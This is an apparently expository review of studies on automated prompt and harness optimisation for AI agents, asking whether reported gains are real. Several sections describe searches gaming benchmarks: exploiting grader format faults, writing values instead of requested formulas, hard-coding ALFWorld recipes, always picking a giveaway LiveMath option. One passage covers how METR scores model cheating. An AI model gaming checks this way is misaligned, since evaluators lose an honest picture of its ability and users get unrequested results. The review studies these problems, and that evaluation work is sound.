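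Many of the rules suit a grader that accepts only one answer format. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the grader accepted only a bare integer. GPT-5.4 nano scored 32.0% with the original prompt and 87.3% with the optimised one. Adding one sentence about the answer format to the original prompt raised its score to 86.7%. When the grader also accepted equivalent ways of writing the answer, the model scored 85.8% with the original prompt, so it had already been solving most of the problems.

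Other rules exploit changes that developers made to the benchmark version they released with their method. The OfficeQA version released with SkillOpt-Lite omits the official instruction to answer with a bare value, and the search gained points by adding an equivalent one. The official SpreadsheetBench grader recalculates formulas, but the released one does not, so it treats every cell with a formula as empty. The rule there tells the model to write computed values instead of formulas.

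Zeng and colleagues then repaired the evaluations by restoring the official version or grading answers on meaning rather than wording. On LiveMath, they scored only questions without a flawed answer option. The median gain across the 22 pairs with a repaired evaluation fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

| Benchmark and model | Gain from the full prompt or skill file (points) | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
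|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, GPT-5.4 nano | 55.3 | 54.7 | 1.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| OfficeQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.4 nano | 23.3 | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| LiveMath, GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| PUPA, GPT-5.4 nano | 18.3 | 19.3 | No shortcut found |

The PUPA benchmark shows why the repairs are stronger evidence than the 90% figure. It tests whether a model can ask an outside model for help without revealing the user's private details. The rule is to replace those details with placeholders, which is what the task requires, so a gain that fits in one sentence may be real. The one-rule test shows only that a gain is simple, so the repair is needed to find out whether the gain depends on a fault in the grading.

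The appendix to the audit describes several exceptions. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, 5 to 8 points of the gain remained after the repair because GEPA's prompts improved the search for relevant articles. The researchers found no shortcut in HoVer, which tests whether models can check claims against several articles. The rule recovered 91% of the HoVer gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only 43% and 41% for the other two models, whose gains seem to depend on several search strategies.

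On LiveMath, the gain came from a shortcut, but the models often ignored the rule without the full skill file. They chose the flawed option in 4%, 54% and 27% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 67%, 86% and 92% with the full file. The full file gives a reason for choosing the option, makes it the default and repeats the instruction just before the final answer. The search had found both a shortcut and wording that made the models more likely to use it.

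The audit has some weaknesses. Two of the three tested models also graded answers by meaning, although both had to accept an answer for it to count and both saw the reference answer. Some repaired benchmarks also left little room for improvement. On DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, the original prompt already scored 88% to 94%. Lack of room does not explain the result on OfficeQA, where the optimised files gained almost nothing even though the original prompt left 35 to 39 points to gain.

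The optimisers had selected their files using the faulty grading, so they might have found better ones if they had used the repaired grading from the start. To check, Zeng and colleagues reran GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite on four of the benchmarks. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, the two optimisers gained at most 1.9 points, except for one gain of 5.8. GEPA again improved the search for articles on HotpotQA.

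### Why searches find shortcuts before small improvements

The SpreadsheetBench results suggest why large gains so often turn out to be shortcuts. Under the faulty grader, writing values instead of formulas was worth about 30 points, or about 12 of the 39 validation tasks, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite searches with GPT-5.4 nano found this shortcut. Under the repaired grader it was still worth about 6 points, or two or three tasks, because the spreadsheet program that recalculated the formulas could not evaluate some functions. A gain that small is hard to tell from noise, and only two of 12 new prompts and skill files kept the shortcut.

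A fault in the grading can affect most tasks in a benchmark, so a change that exploits it produces a gain large enough to stand out from the noise. Real improvements to how an agent works often help on only a few tasks. A search can therefore find shortcuts easily but miss real improvements, even though it treats both the same way.

The size of a gain doesn't show whether it came from a shortcut or a real improvement. Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering to improve two models' scores in ALFWorld by 16 to 32 points, and found no shortcut in the evaluation. The starting harness kept only the last two steps of the agent's history, and one search gained 29 points by changing only this limit. That fixed a real defect, since the agent could forget which cupboards it had opened, but a large gain of this kind may reflect the poor starting harness more than the quality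 of the search.

Even with a repaired grader, a high score may not mean that users get what they asked for. In SpreadsheetBench, 151 of the 281 test tasks ask for a formula, but the repaired grader compares only the resulting values. Agentic Harness Engineering gained 11 to 13 points on the formula tasks with two models, but only 3 to 4 points on the other tasks. A user who asked for a formula would get a number that does not update when the data change, and the benchmark would still count the task as solved.

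### Hard-coded harnesses

A search that can edit code has more ways to take a shortcut. A Meta-Harness search produced the 503-line ALFWorld harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that won none of the 50 search games with the starting harness. The new harness won all 50. Besides its table of object locations and sentence patterns, it contains recipes, such as taking an object to the microwave to heat it. A similar search for a 2-billion-parameter model also produced a harness that never called the model. For larger models, the searches put much of the same information into prompts, templates and rules.

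Ding and colleagues held back 120 games, which included rooms and task types missing from the search set. The harness still won 93.3% of them. It contained a recipe for cooling objects in the fridge, although no search game required cooling. Ding and colleagues suspect that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, already knew the benchmark well, though common knowledge about fridges would have been enough for this recipe.

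LiveMath gives several possible versions of a mathematical result and asks for the strongest one that can be proved. In some questions, one choice is that another option is true but a stronger result exists. According to Zeng and colleagues, this choice appears in 85 of the 177 questions and is correct in all 85. It appears in 21 of the 35 questions in the search set, which made the pattern easy to find.

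All three systems that Ding and colleagues tested on LiveMath found this shortcut. For the 0.8-billion-parameter model, Meta-Harness wrote a harness that looks for the sentence and selects that option without calling the model. SkillOpt wrote advice to treat the option as the default, and Agentic Harness Engineering added a similar instruction to the system prompt. The harness from Meta-Harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included the option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. Its overall score of 60% therefore depended mostly on how often the option appeared.

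### When is a shortcut a legitimate solution?

Whether such code counts as a shortcut depends on the intended task. Ding and colleagues call a mechanism overfitting if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark or search set instead of improving the agent's general ability to achieve the task's objective. They add that its benefit may disappear on new cases that have the same objective but lack the pattern.

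The LiveMath rule clearly fits that definition. The objective is to judge which mathematical statements can be proved, but the rule works only because of how someone wrote the questions. It would not help a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem can be strengthened, because they have no list of options to apply it to.

The ALFWorld harness is harder to classify. For winning ALFWorld games, 503 lines of ordinary code that win 93% of new ones are an excellent solution, and they avoid the cost of running a model. A warehouse with fixed commands and fixed shelves might prefer such a program to a language model. But ALFWorld is meant to measure how well an agent can plan and act in a household, where people phrase requests in their own words and keep things in unexpected places. Matching fixed sentences is a shortcut for that purpose, though the fact that soap is often near a sink is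 still useful.

This explains an apparent disagreement between the two papers. Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut in ALFWorld because they looked for faults in the evaluation, and ALFWorld counts a game as won only when the agent has won it. Ding and colleagues examined what the harness relied on. In the four-part division of $\hat{S} - R$, the harness's failures in real homes would mostly fall under $C - R$, since the benchmark grades correctly but covers a narrow range of situations. The LiveMath rule falls under $B - C$ because it depends on a fault in the questions.

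The same distinction applies to answer formats. If another program will read an agent's output and accepts only integers, an instruction to write bare integers belongs in the design. But the user could have added that instruction without a search, and it is not evidence that the agent has become better at mathematics.

A practical test is to change details that the intended task leaves open, such as the wording of the ALFWorld commands or the room where the soap is kept, and see whether the gain remains. Ding and colleagues expect hard-coded recipes to fail after even small changes, but do not report testing this. Even if the harness passed, its score would not measure the language model, which contributes nothing, so the search would have found a good program but not an agent.

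### How the scoring of cheating changes a result

Once evaluators detect a shortcut, they still have to decide how to score it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust, so they are better evidence of how much the scoring rule matters than of what the model can do.

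Which harness a search keeps can also depend on how the evaluators score cheating. Suppose harness A solves 50 of 100 tasks and never cheats, while harness B solves 45 and passes another 10 by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, A wins 50% to 45%. If the evaluators discard the runs with cheating, B has solved 45 of 90 and the two tie at 50%. If cheating counts as success, or nobody notices it, B wins 55% to 50%.

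## Is the gain a better design or only more computation?

A harness can raise its score without a shortcut or a better idea, simply by having the model do more work on each task. If an agent fixes the date-parsing bug in 40% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.4)^k$$

The success rate is 78% with three attempts and 92% with five. A search that adds a retry loop will count this increase as a better design, although anyone could have achieved it by running the old design five times.

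The selected harness may use more computation on each task than the starting harness did. The search also used extra computation to attempt every search task many times, with feedback from the results. A fair comparison therefore gives the starting harness the same number of attempts and the same feedback, but keeps its design unchanged.

Making several attempts helps only if there is a way to pick out a successful one. Tests or another model can do this. For questions with short answers, the agent can take the most common answer. This rarely works for code, because two correct fixes seldom have the same text.

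### Searches that rediscover repeated sampling

Automated searches often arrive at designs that make several attempts at a task. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested agents on building other agents and found that they kept converging on parallel sampling with majority voting, along with varied prompts and code execution. The best designs for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench tasks were simpler, with one loop and a few tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another automated search, added a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose one.

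If a search produces a majority-vote design, that design has to beat a majority vote that a person could write in a few lines. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made this comparison with GPT-4.1 nano, choosing designs on AIME problems from 2024 and testing them on problems from 2025. They ran Meta Agent Search, the program-search system ShinkaEvolve, and a baseline that asks a model for about 50 unrelated designs and keeps the best. All three chose designs that did worse on the 2025 problems than a hand-written majority vote.

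Noisy selection was a large part of the problem. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen designs ten times, the designs' scores on the 2024 problems fell, and ShinkaEvolve's design beat the one from random sampling only 49% of the time. When they retested the most promising candidates before the final choice, random sampling produced a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which a person could have written without any search. The search had therefore been able to write a competitive design even before the selection method improved.

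*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested whether Meta Agent Search benefits from seeing its earlier designs. Averaged over four question-answering datasets and three runs, the chosen agents scored 52.2% on held-out questions when the meta agent saw all its earlier designs, 55.2% when it saw only the best ones, and 55.9% when it saw only the starting library. All three averages were higher than the best starting agent's 49.0%, but most of the improvement seems to have come from writing and testing many candidates, and little from learning between rounds.

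### Four ways to spend the same budget

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* applied the matched-budget test to agents that work over many steps. It used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method began with the same minimal harness, which gives the model a command line and nothing else. Each had a budget of five attempts per task, and the results are averages over two runs. The methods differ in what they do with the attempts:

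- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and chooses one.
- Sequential refinement keeps the starting harness too, but each new attempt begins with a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution is a design search, here Agentic Harness Engineering. It attempts every task once, rewrites a single shared harness in light of the results, and repeats this until it has tried five versions.
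- Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task after each attempt, so it adapts to one task and produces nothing reusable.

The researchers ran each method with and without the benchmark's tests. When the tests were available, each method could use the results as feedback or to make its final choice. Otherwise, a model judged the parallel attempts, and the other methods used their latest version.

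| Method | Without tests (%) | With tests (%) | With tests, at least one success in five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling gained 4.1 points and harness evolution lost 0.8. Zeng and colleagues typically measured noise of 3.5 to 4.0 points on 53 Terminal-Bench tasks, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points for the difference between two of these averages. The gain from parallel sampling is therefore probably real, while the effect of harness evolution could be zero. Even the starting harness's score varied with GPT-5.4 mini, averaging 59.4% in one set of runs and 56.9% in the other.

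With tests, parallel sampling's lead over harness evolution grows to 12.3 points (82.0% versus 69.7%), but the two scores measure different things. Parallel sampling gets credit if any of its five attempts passes, because the tests pick that attempt. Harness evolution uses the tests to pick a harness, which must then succeed in one attempt. When both methods get credit for any success in five attempts, the gap shrinks to 3 points. That gap comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 74.1% of tasks with parallel sampling and 64.6% with harness evolution. The other two models together solved about 86% with either method.

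Sequential refinement is a closer comparison to harness evolution because it also uses the results of earlier attempts. It solved 87.1% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 79.0% for harness evolution, and it did better with all three models. For a fixed set of tasks, feedback on a task was more useful for retrying that task than for improving a harness shared by all 89 tasks.

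The edits help explain why. In harness scaling, the meta agent mostly wrote down facts about the task the agent had just failed. After the agent failed to build one piece of software, the meta agent recorded which version of a tool to install and how long to wait, and the agent passed on the third attempt. Those notes serve the same purpose as the summary in sequential refinement. The researchers judged that most such edits saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, while a set of hard tasks stayed unsolved.

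Doubling the budget to ten attempts, which was done only with Opus 4.6, did not change the pattern. With tests, parallel sampling rose from 84.8% to 88.7%, and harness evolution from 73.0% to 73.6%. Without tests, parallel sampling fell from 74.7% to 73.6%, so the five extra attempts did not help when a model had to choose among them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten models, uses the term "verification gap" for an agent's failure to pick a correct answer it has produced.

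An attempt is also a rough unit of computation, because attempts can differ greatly in length. The budget leaves out the computation used to rewrite the harness, which the researchers describe as very small. Including it would only weaken the case for evolution. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts uncached tokens instead of attempts, leaving out text that the model has already processed and stored. It compared the coding agent Kimi Code with two methods that repeatedly propose and test solutions. The two methods' early advantage over Kimi Code shrank as the budget grew. These methods improve solutions, not harnesses, but the result shows that the size of the budget can affect a comparison as much as the choice of method.

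### Is the comparison unfair to a reusable harness?

Most users do not have tests like Terminal-Bench's to choose among five attempts. Someone who reports a crash in a date parser has no hidden test file to check the repair, and writing one may take as long as fixing the bug. Some tasks do come with a check, such as a mathematical proof that software can verify or a program that must give the same output as an older one. For those tasks, retrying until the check passes is a legitimate way to work, and a new harness has to do better than retrying.

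No one else can reach the 82.0%. The result without tests also isn't a fair trial of harness evolution, because the search ran without tests too. A company usually has tests while it is designing an agent and none afterwards.

The study's held-out experiment matches that situation. It used 45 tasks for search and 10 for validation, and held out 34. The starting and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2% in single attempts at the held-out tasks. A search with twice the budget, again using only Opus 4.6, changed the score from 63.3% to 63.0%.

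This is the study's most relevant evidence against the evolved harnesses, but it is imprecise. With 34 tasks, two runs and three models, the same noise estimate gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way, not counting differences between repeated searches. The study could therefore have missed a true gain of 3.4 points, the median in papers on agent design. The researchers also did not run parallel sampling with a judge on the 34 tasks, reasoning that it produces no reusable harness. That run would have shown what a user gains by spending the money on extra attempts, and they could have given the evolved harness five attempts as well.

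The company also has to search for a reusable harness only once, an advantage that a comparison at a fixed budget per task leaves out. Five rounds on 45 search tasks and 10 validation tasks take 275 attempts. Parallel sampling uses four extra attempts on every future task, so the search would make up for its 275 attempts after about 69 tasks if the evolved harness did as well in one attempt as the old one did in five. Without a gain on held-out tasks, nothing offsets the attempts used in the search.

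El and colleagues worked out this trade-off in money. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, $c_1$ and $p_1$ the cost per question and success rate of the designed agent, and $c_2$ and $p_2$ those of the best hand-designed one. After $n$ questions, the designed agent has the lower cost per correct answer if

$$\frac{C_0 + n c_1}{n p_1} < \frac{c_2}{p_2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\left(c_2\,\frac{p_1}{p_2} - c_1\right) > C_0$$

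If the bracket is negative or zero, the search never recovers its cost, however many questions the agent answers. On the reading benchmark DROP, the designed agent scored 72.6% and the hand-designed one 64.8%, so recovering the cost was possible only if the designed agent cost less than 12% more per question. The search recovered its cost after about 15,000 questions on both DROP and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but never did on the other two datasets. On one of those, MGSM, the score rose from 38.4% to 51.8%. The designed agent got about a third more answers right, so its cost per question must have been higher by at least as much.

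Cost per correct answer undervalues accuracy where mistakes are expensive. A hospital might pay twice as much for an agent that makes fewer errors. But it could also spend that money on more attempts with the old agent, so comparing the two at equal cost still matters.

### The case that the design deserves the credit

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a search system developed at Salesforce in *DarwinX*. Their harness's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.5 rose from 75.5% to 83.2%, on the same 89 tasks that guided the search. They give two reasons for thinking that more computation did not cause the gain.

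Terminus 2, a simple agent on the same model, reached only 78.0% at a higher setting for reasoning effort. But Terminus 2 is a different harness, so its score doesn't show what the starting harness would have achieved with more computation. The results also list the starting harness at default effort and the evolved one at high effort, so the 7.7-point gain may come partly from the higher setting. The coding agent Codex scored 83.1% with the same model at the higher setting, level with the evolved harness.

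The other reason is that the evolved harness added much more work per task on the tasks that only it solved. On 69 tasks that both versions solved, it took a median of 13 turns instead of 12. On the six that only it solved, it took 22 turns instead of 11 and used 380,000 tokens instead of 89,000. Zhang, Dai and colleagues conclude that evolution improved how the harness determines when to continue working.

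An agent that uses more tokens only where they are needed would be better designed than one that repeats every task five times. But 380,000 tokens would also have been enough for about four attempts with the starting harness, and some of those might have passed. Looking at newly solved tasks also favours the evolved harness, because these are the tasks where persistence worked. To settle the question, the researchers would have to add up the tokens used across all 89 tasks, including the failures, and give the starting harness the same total.

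### How to divide a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues built that comparison into a general method, which also takes out the benchmark-specific tricks. They compare the starting harness $H_0$ and the evolved harness $\hat{H}$ with two altered versions. The compute-matched baseline $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting harness with about as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example through repeated attempts and a vote. If the evolved harness uses no more than the starting one, the baseline is simply $H_0$. The neutralised harness $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved one with any detected overfitting switched off and everything else left in place. Three differences then add up to the search-set gain:

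$$\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)}_{T} \;+\; \underbrace{S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})}_{O}$$

$T$ is the part of the total gain that test-time scaling can reproduce, $O$ is the part due to detected overfitting, and $G$ is the rest. Ding and colleagues report each as a percentage of the total gain, limited to the range 0 to 100. They calculate the parts only if the total gain is statistically significant.

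The Meta-Harness search that produced the rule against large repairs ran the small model Qwen3-4B on 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The evolved harness solved 13 more tasks than the starting one, a gain of 27.1 points, but made 1.44 times as many model calls. The original score allowed two attempts per task, so the matched baseline got three, which is close to $2 \times 1.44 = 2.88$. The third attempt solved three more tasks, so $T$ is 3/48, or 6.3 points. Switching off the rule against large repairs lost three tasks, so $O$ is also 6.3 points. The remaining seven tasks give $G = 14.6$ points, or 54% of the gain. Part of that remainder comes from a warning, useful in almost any project, that an edit command has left every file unchanged.

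The significance test applies only to the total of 13 tasks, so the split within a single row is much less certain than the gain itself.

### What 21 gains consisted of

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search system, of which 21 had a significant search-set gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%. Together they made up more than half of it in 14 of the 21 cases. The overall average hides large differences between benchmarks, as averages over each benchmark's rows show:

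| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld, with its hard-coded harnesses, and LiveMath, with its giveaway option, supply 13 of the 21 cases. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would account for 44% of the gain and test-time scaling for 22%.

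CREATE is the clearest case of more computation raising the score. A model must give many varied answers to a question, and larger sets of good, diverse answers score higher, so making more calls raises the score almost automatically. Meta-Harness wrote a harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 that makes 20 calls per question with differently worded prompts. The matched baseline achieved 49% of that harness's gain, so the varied prompts may also have helped. With a Qwen model, the matched baseline scored higher than the evolved harness. SkillOpt, which can't add calls, made no significant gain on CREATE.

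On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain remained after both corrections. The largest gain, 33.3 points for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, came mainly from a harness that detects when the software fails to read the model's command. The starting harness did not catch these failures, and nothing in the fix refers to the benchmark.

### Why the remainder is an upper bound

$G$ is what is left after subtracting the explanations that someone looked for and found. It still includes any trick that the audit missed or that is too entangled with useful code to switch off separately. It can also include selection luck, because if the audit finds no overfitting, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ equals $\hat{H}$ and a lucky search score counts in full towards $G$.

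Two of the SWE-bench searches, for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, gained four and six tasks out of 48, and Ding and colleagues attributed both gains entirely to the remainder. The gains are small enough that luck could explain much of them, and both evolved harnesses did worse than the starting one on 50 held-out tasks.

$G$ can also be too low. If the matched baseline gets credit whenever any attempt passes, it relies on the tests to identify a correct attempt, as parallel sampling did on Terminal-Bench. $G$ would then understate the value of a harness whose contribution is to choose well among its own attempts. The bound holds only if the baseline combines its attempts in a way that a user could copy.

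The held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in eight, excluding ALFWorld, where the hard-coded rules also fit the held-out games. In four cases, the evolved harness did worse than the starting one. The winner's curse would shrink the gains somewhat even without overfitting, so the losses and the gains that fell by more than half are more worrying than the smaller drops. A held-out test can't show whether a gain comes from test-time scaling, because making 20 calls per question helps as much on new questions as on old ones.

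### Choosing by validation score

The usual safeguard is to keep the candidate that scores best on a validation set. In 16 Meta-Harness searches, Ding and colleagues compared the candidate with the best search score with the one that had the best validation score. On held-out tasks, the candidate chosen by validation score did better by an average of 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, 8.0 on ALFWorld and 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly worse on CREATE. Choosing by validation score improved the held-out result in 10 searches and lowered it in six.

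In 14 of the 16, its held-out gain still fell short of the original search-set gain. That is a demanding standard because luck inflates the search-set gain, and an extra 8 points on new tasks is worth having even if a gap remains. Several things limited how much validation helped. The validation sets were small, with 24 tasks for SWE-bench Verified and 18 for LiveMath, so a single task was worth 4 to 6 points. The proposer received the total validation score during the search, so the set was not a fully independent test. On LiveMath, choosing the giveaway option also raises the validation score. Validation can also only select from the candidates the proposer wrote.

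### What depends on human judgement

An AI agent does most of the analysis, and a person reviews two decisions that can change the result: how to match the computation and which mechanisms to switch off.

Agentic Harness Engineering, for example, raised the average number of calls per CREATE question from 1.04 to 2.46. Ding and colleagues compared the evolved harness with three runs of the starting harness, which used about 3.1 calls, or 27% more. By this comparison, test-time scaling explains 75% of the gain. Two runs would have used about 15% fewer calls than the evolved harness and would probably have explained less of the gain. Counting tokens instead of calls could also change the figure, because calls vary in length.

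What to switch off depends on what the agent is for. Someone who only wants to win ALFWorld games would leave the hard-coded rules in place. Whether to switch off the patch-size rule is less clear, since many maintainers do prefer small repairs. Ding and colleagues publish the procedure and the harnesses, so others can repeat the analysis with different choices, but they don't report how often two reviewers would agree.

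## Do selected designs carry over to new tasks, benchmarks and models?

Even when a gain doesn't come from luck, shortcuts or extra computation, it may depend on the tasks, benchmark and model used in the search. A harness that helps one model fix bugs in Django may not help on other projects, in other kinds of programming or with the model that a company switches to next year, so each case needs to be tested separately.

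### What to hold out for each claim

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a held-out test should match how general an agent is supposed to be, and they distinguish four levels of generality. If an agent does one task under fixed conditions, the test needs only new examples of the same kind. If the conditions will change, the test needs examples that differ from those used in development. A test of an agent for a whole domain, such as programming, needs types of task that the agent's developers never used, and a test of a fully general agent needs domains they never used.

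Suppose a search uses bug reports from 12 Python projects. Other bug reports from those projects would test the first level, and bug reports from new projects would test the second. Writing a program from scratch would test the third level, and booking a flight would test the fourth.

All four levels concern tasks. To test whether a harness works with a new model, researchers have to freeze the harness and replace the model. Repeating the search with each model tests the search method instead. For example, *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with four models, but with a new search for each one.

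### New tasks from the same benchmark

In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the largest held-out set in these studies. They searched for a harness using 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. The model was GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off, and the starting harness gave it only a command line.

HarnessCompass adds three things to the usual loop. A "generalization gate" instructs the proposer to reject edits that name a particular task, test or function. After a failure, the system asks the agent where the harness hindered it, and keeps only the reported problems that the trace supports. It also develops code changes and changes to the written guidance separately, then merges them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added these parts one at a time and also ran Agentic Harness Engineering for comparison.

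| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% | – |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 63.0% | 54.7% | 3.1 points (14 tasks) |
| HarnessCompass, gate only | 62.0% | 58.4% | 6.8 points (31 tasks) |
| Gate and agent feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% | 4.2 points (19 tasks) |
| All three parts | 66.0% | 60.4% | 8.8 points (40 tasks) |

To judge such differences, count the tasks on which the two harnesses disagree. If the new harness solves $b$ tasks that the old one failed, and fails $c$ that the old one solved, then on $n$ tasks

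$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The approximation works best when $b$ and $c$ are not too far apart. It accounts for both noise between runs and chance in which tasks are in the test set. If two harnesses disagree on 90 of 450 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.5$ tasks, or 2.1 points. A gain of 40 tasks would then be well beyond chance, but the 14-task gain in Agentic Harness Engineering would not.

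Two versions of HarnessCompass tied at 66.0% on the search tasks but finished 21 tasks apart on the held-out ones. A third version, with only the gate, had a lower search score but beat one of them by about 12 held-out tasks. Choosing the version with the highest search score could therefore have selected the one that did worst of the three on held-out tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each row of the table appears to come from a single search and another search might have produced a different order.

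Even the 8.8-point gain supports only a claim at the first level, because the 50 search tasks are a random sample from the same 12 projects as the other 450. Django has 231 of the 500 problems and accounts for about 25 of the roughly 46 additional problems the final harness solved. As part of the gate, the proposer is asked to consider whether an edit would help with a library it has never seen, but a test on the same libraries can't show whether the edit helps with new ones.

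*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) provides better evidence on repeated searches. It reports 12 searches for every combination of method, model and benchmark. Searches on HumanEval+, a set of short Python functions to write, used 64 tasks and held out 100. Searches on Polyglot used 80 and held out 145. Every method had the same number of test runs, between 8,000 and 10,000 per search.

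One new method chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It first learns a formula that uses the parent's score and eight numbers summarising an edit's text to predict how good the edit will be. It then runs only the most promising of eight proposals.

| Model and held-out set | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel selection | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
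| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

In all four rows, choosing by score improved results on tasks the search had never used. The gains from Huxley-Gödel selection were 3.7 to 6.6 points, or 2.8 to 4.8 times their standard errors, which account only for variation between runs. This is some of the clearest evidence that a score-guided search can find designs that carry over to new tasks.

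A single search would have been a much less reliable guide. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval+, the agents from the 12 Huxley-Gödel searches gained an average of 4.2 points, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If the results are normally distributed, about 18% of such searches will return an agent that scores below the starting agent's average. Even 12 searches did not show clearly which method was better. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the new method led Huxley-Gödel selection by 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 4.7.

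Darzi and colleagues also measured 96 early edits four times each on 16 tasks, then tested the best one on the held-out tasks. It gained 1.6 to 3.2 points, less than the agents from either search did.

The agents in this study are very simple. The starting agent writes a solution, runs the unit tests and retries once, so a search could raise even its held-out score by adding more retries. The equal budgets cover the search but not the work the final agents do on each task.

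These results are more favourable than the earlier ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* found an average held-out gain of zero, and Ding and colleagues found that most gains shrank on held-out tasks.

### From one household chore to the others

The test of ADIAS appears harder. ADIAS searched on one type of ALFWorld game, in which the agent has to find an object, clean it and put it somewhere. Jiang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on all 134 games in the official test set, which cover every type of game.

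Most systems give the proposer a history of earlier candidates. ADIAS also keeps a list of recurring problems, with the evidence for each, the repairs tried so far and their results. In every round it chooses a few problems to work on and the earlier agent that is the best starting point for fixing them. After ten rounds it returns the agent with the most wins in 15 validation games.

That agent won 126 of the 134 test games (94.0%). A fixed agent designed by people won 95, and the harness from Agentic Harness Engineering won 105. Three of the automated searches did worse than the hand-designed agent, with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine winning 93 games, Meta-Harness 80 and SkillOpt none. The searches started from an agent that makes one call to a model and has no memory. SkillOpt could not add memory because it can edit only written advice.

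These comparisons are better evidence of what a search can do from that starting point than of how well the systems work in general. Zeng and colleagues also used Meta-Harness on ALFWorld, but with a different starting harness, and gained 16 points or more.

Jiang and colleagues also repeated the ALFWorld search three times. By the second round, the average validation score of the best agent so far was close to 90%, so the result did not depend on one lucky search. But there were only 15 validation games, so each is worth 6.7 points, and a "best so far" curve can never fall. The curves show that ADIAS quickly finds agents with high validation scores, but not how much the test score varies.

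The other chores were not completely new to the system either. Before its first round, ADIAS searches the web for public information about the benchmark, such as its rules and common mistakes, though not for answers to test games. Without that step, the agent won 111 test games instead of 126.

All ALFWorld game types also share the same kinds of room and style of command. The hard-coded harness that Ding and colleagues examined did almost as well on held-out games without calling a language model. A result of 94.0% could therefore reflect knowledge of ALFWorld as much as better planning.

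### New benchmarks

Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then froze the resulting agents and tested them on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified involves the same kind of work on different projects, which makes it roughly a second-level test in Kapoor and colleagues' terms. Polyglot consists of self-contained exercises in six languages and is closer to the third level.

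They compared both systems with their own, called ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), which never runs a candidate on a benchmark task during the search. In each generation, it works as follows:

1. A model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
2. The agent implements each proposal separately, starting from the same parent.
3. A script discards versions that do not compile, load their tools or stay within the permitted files.
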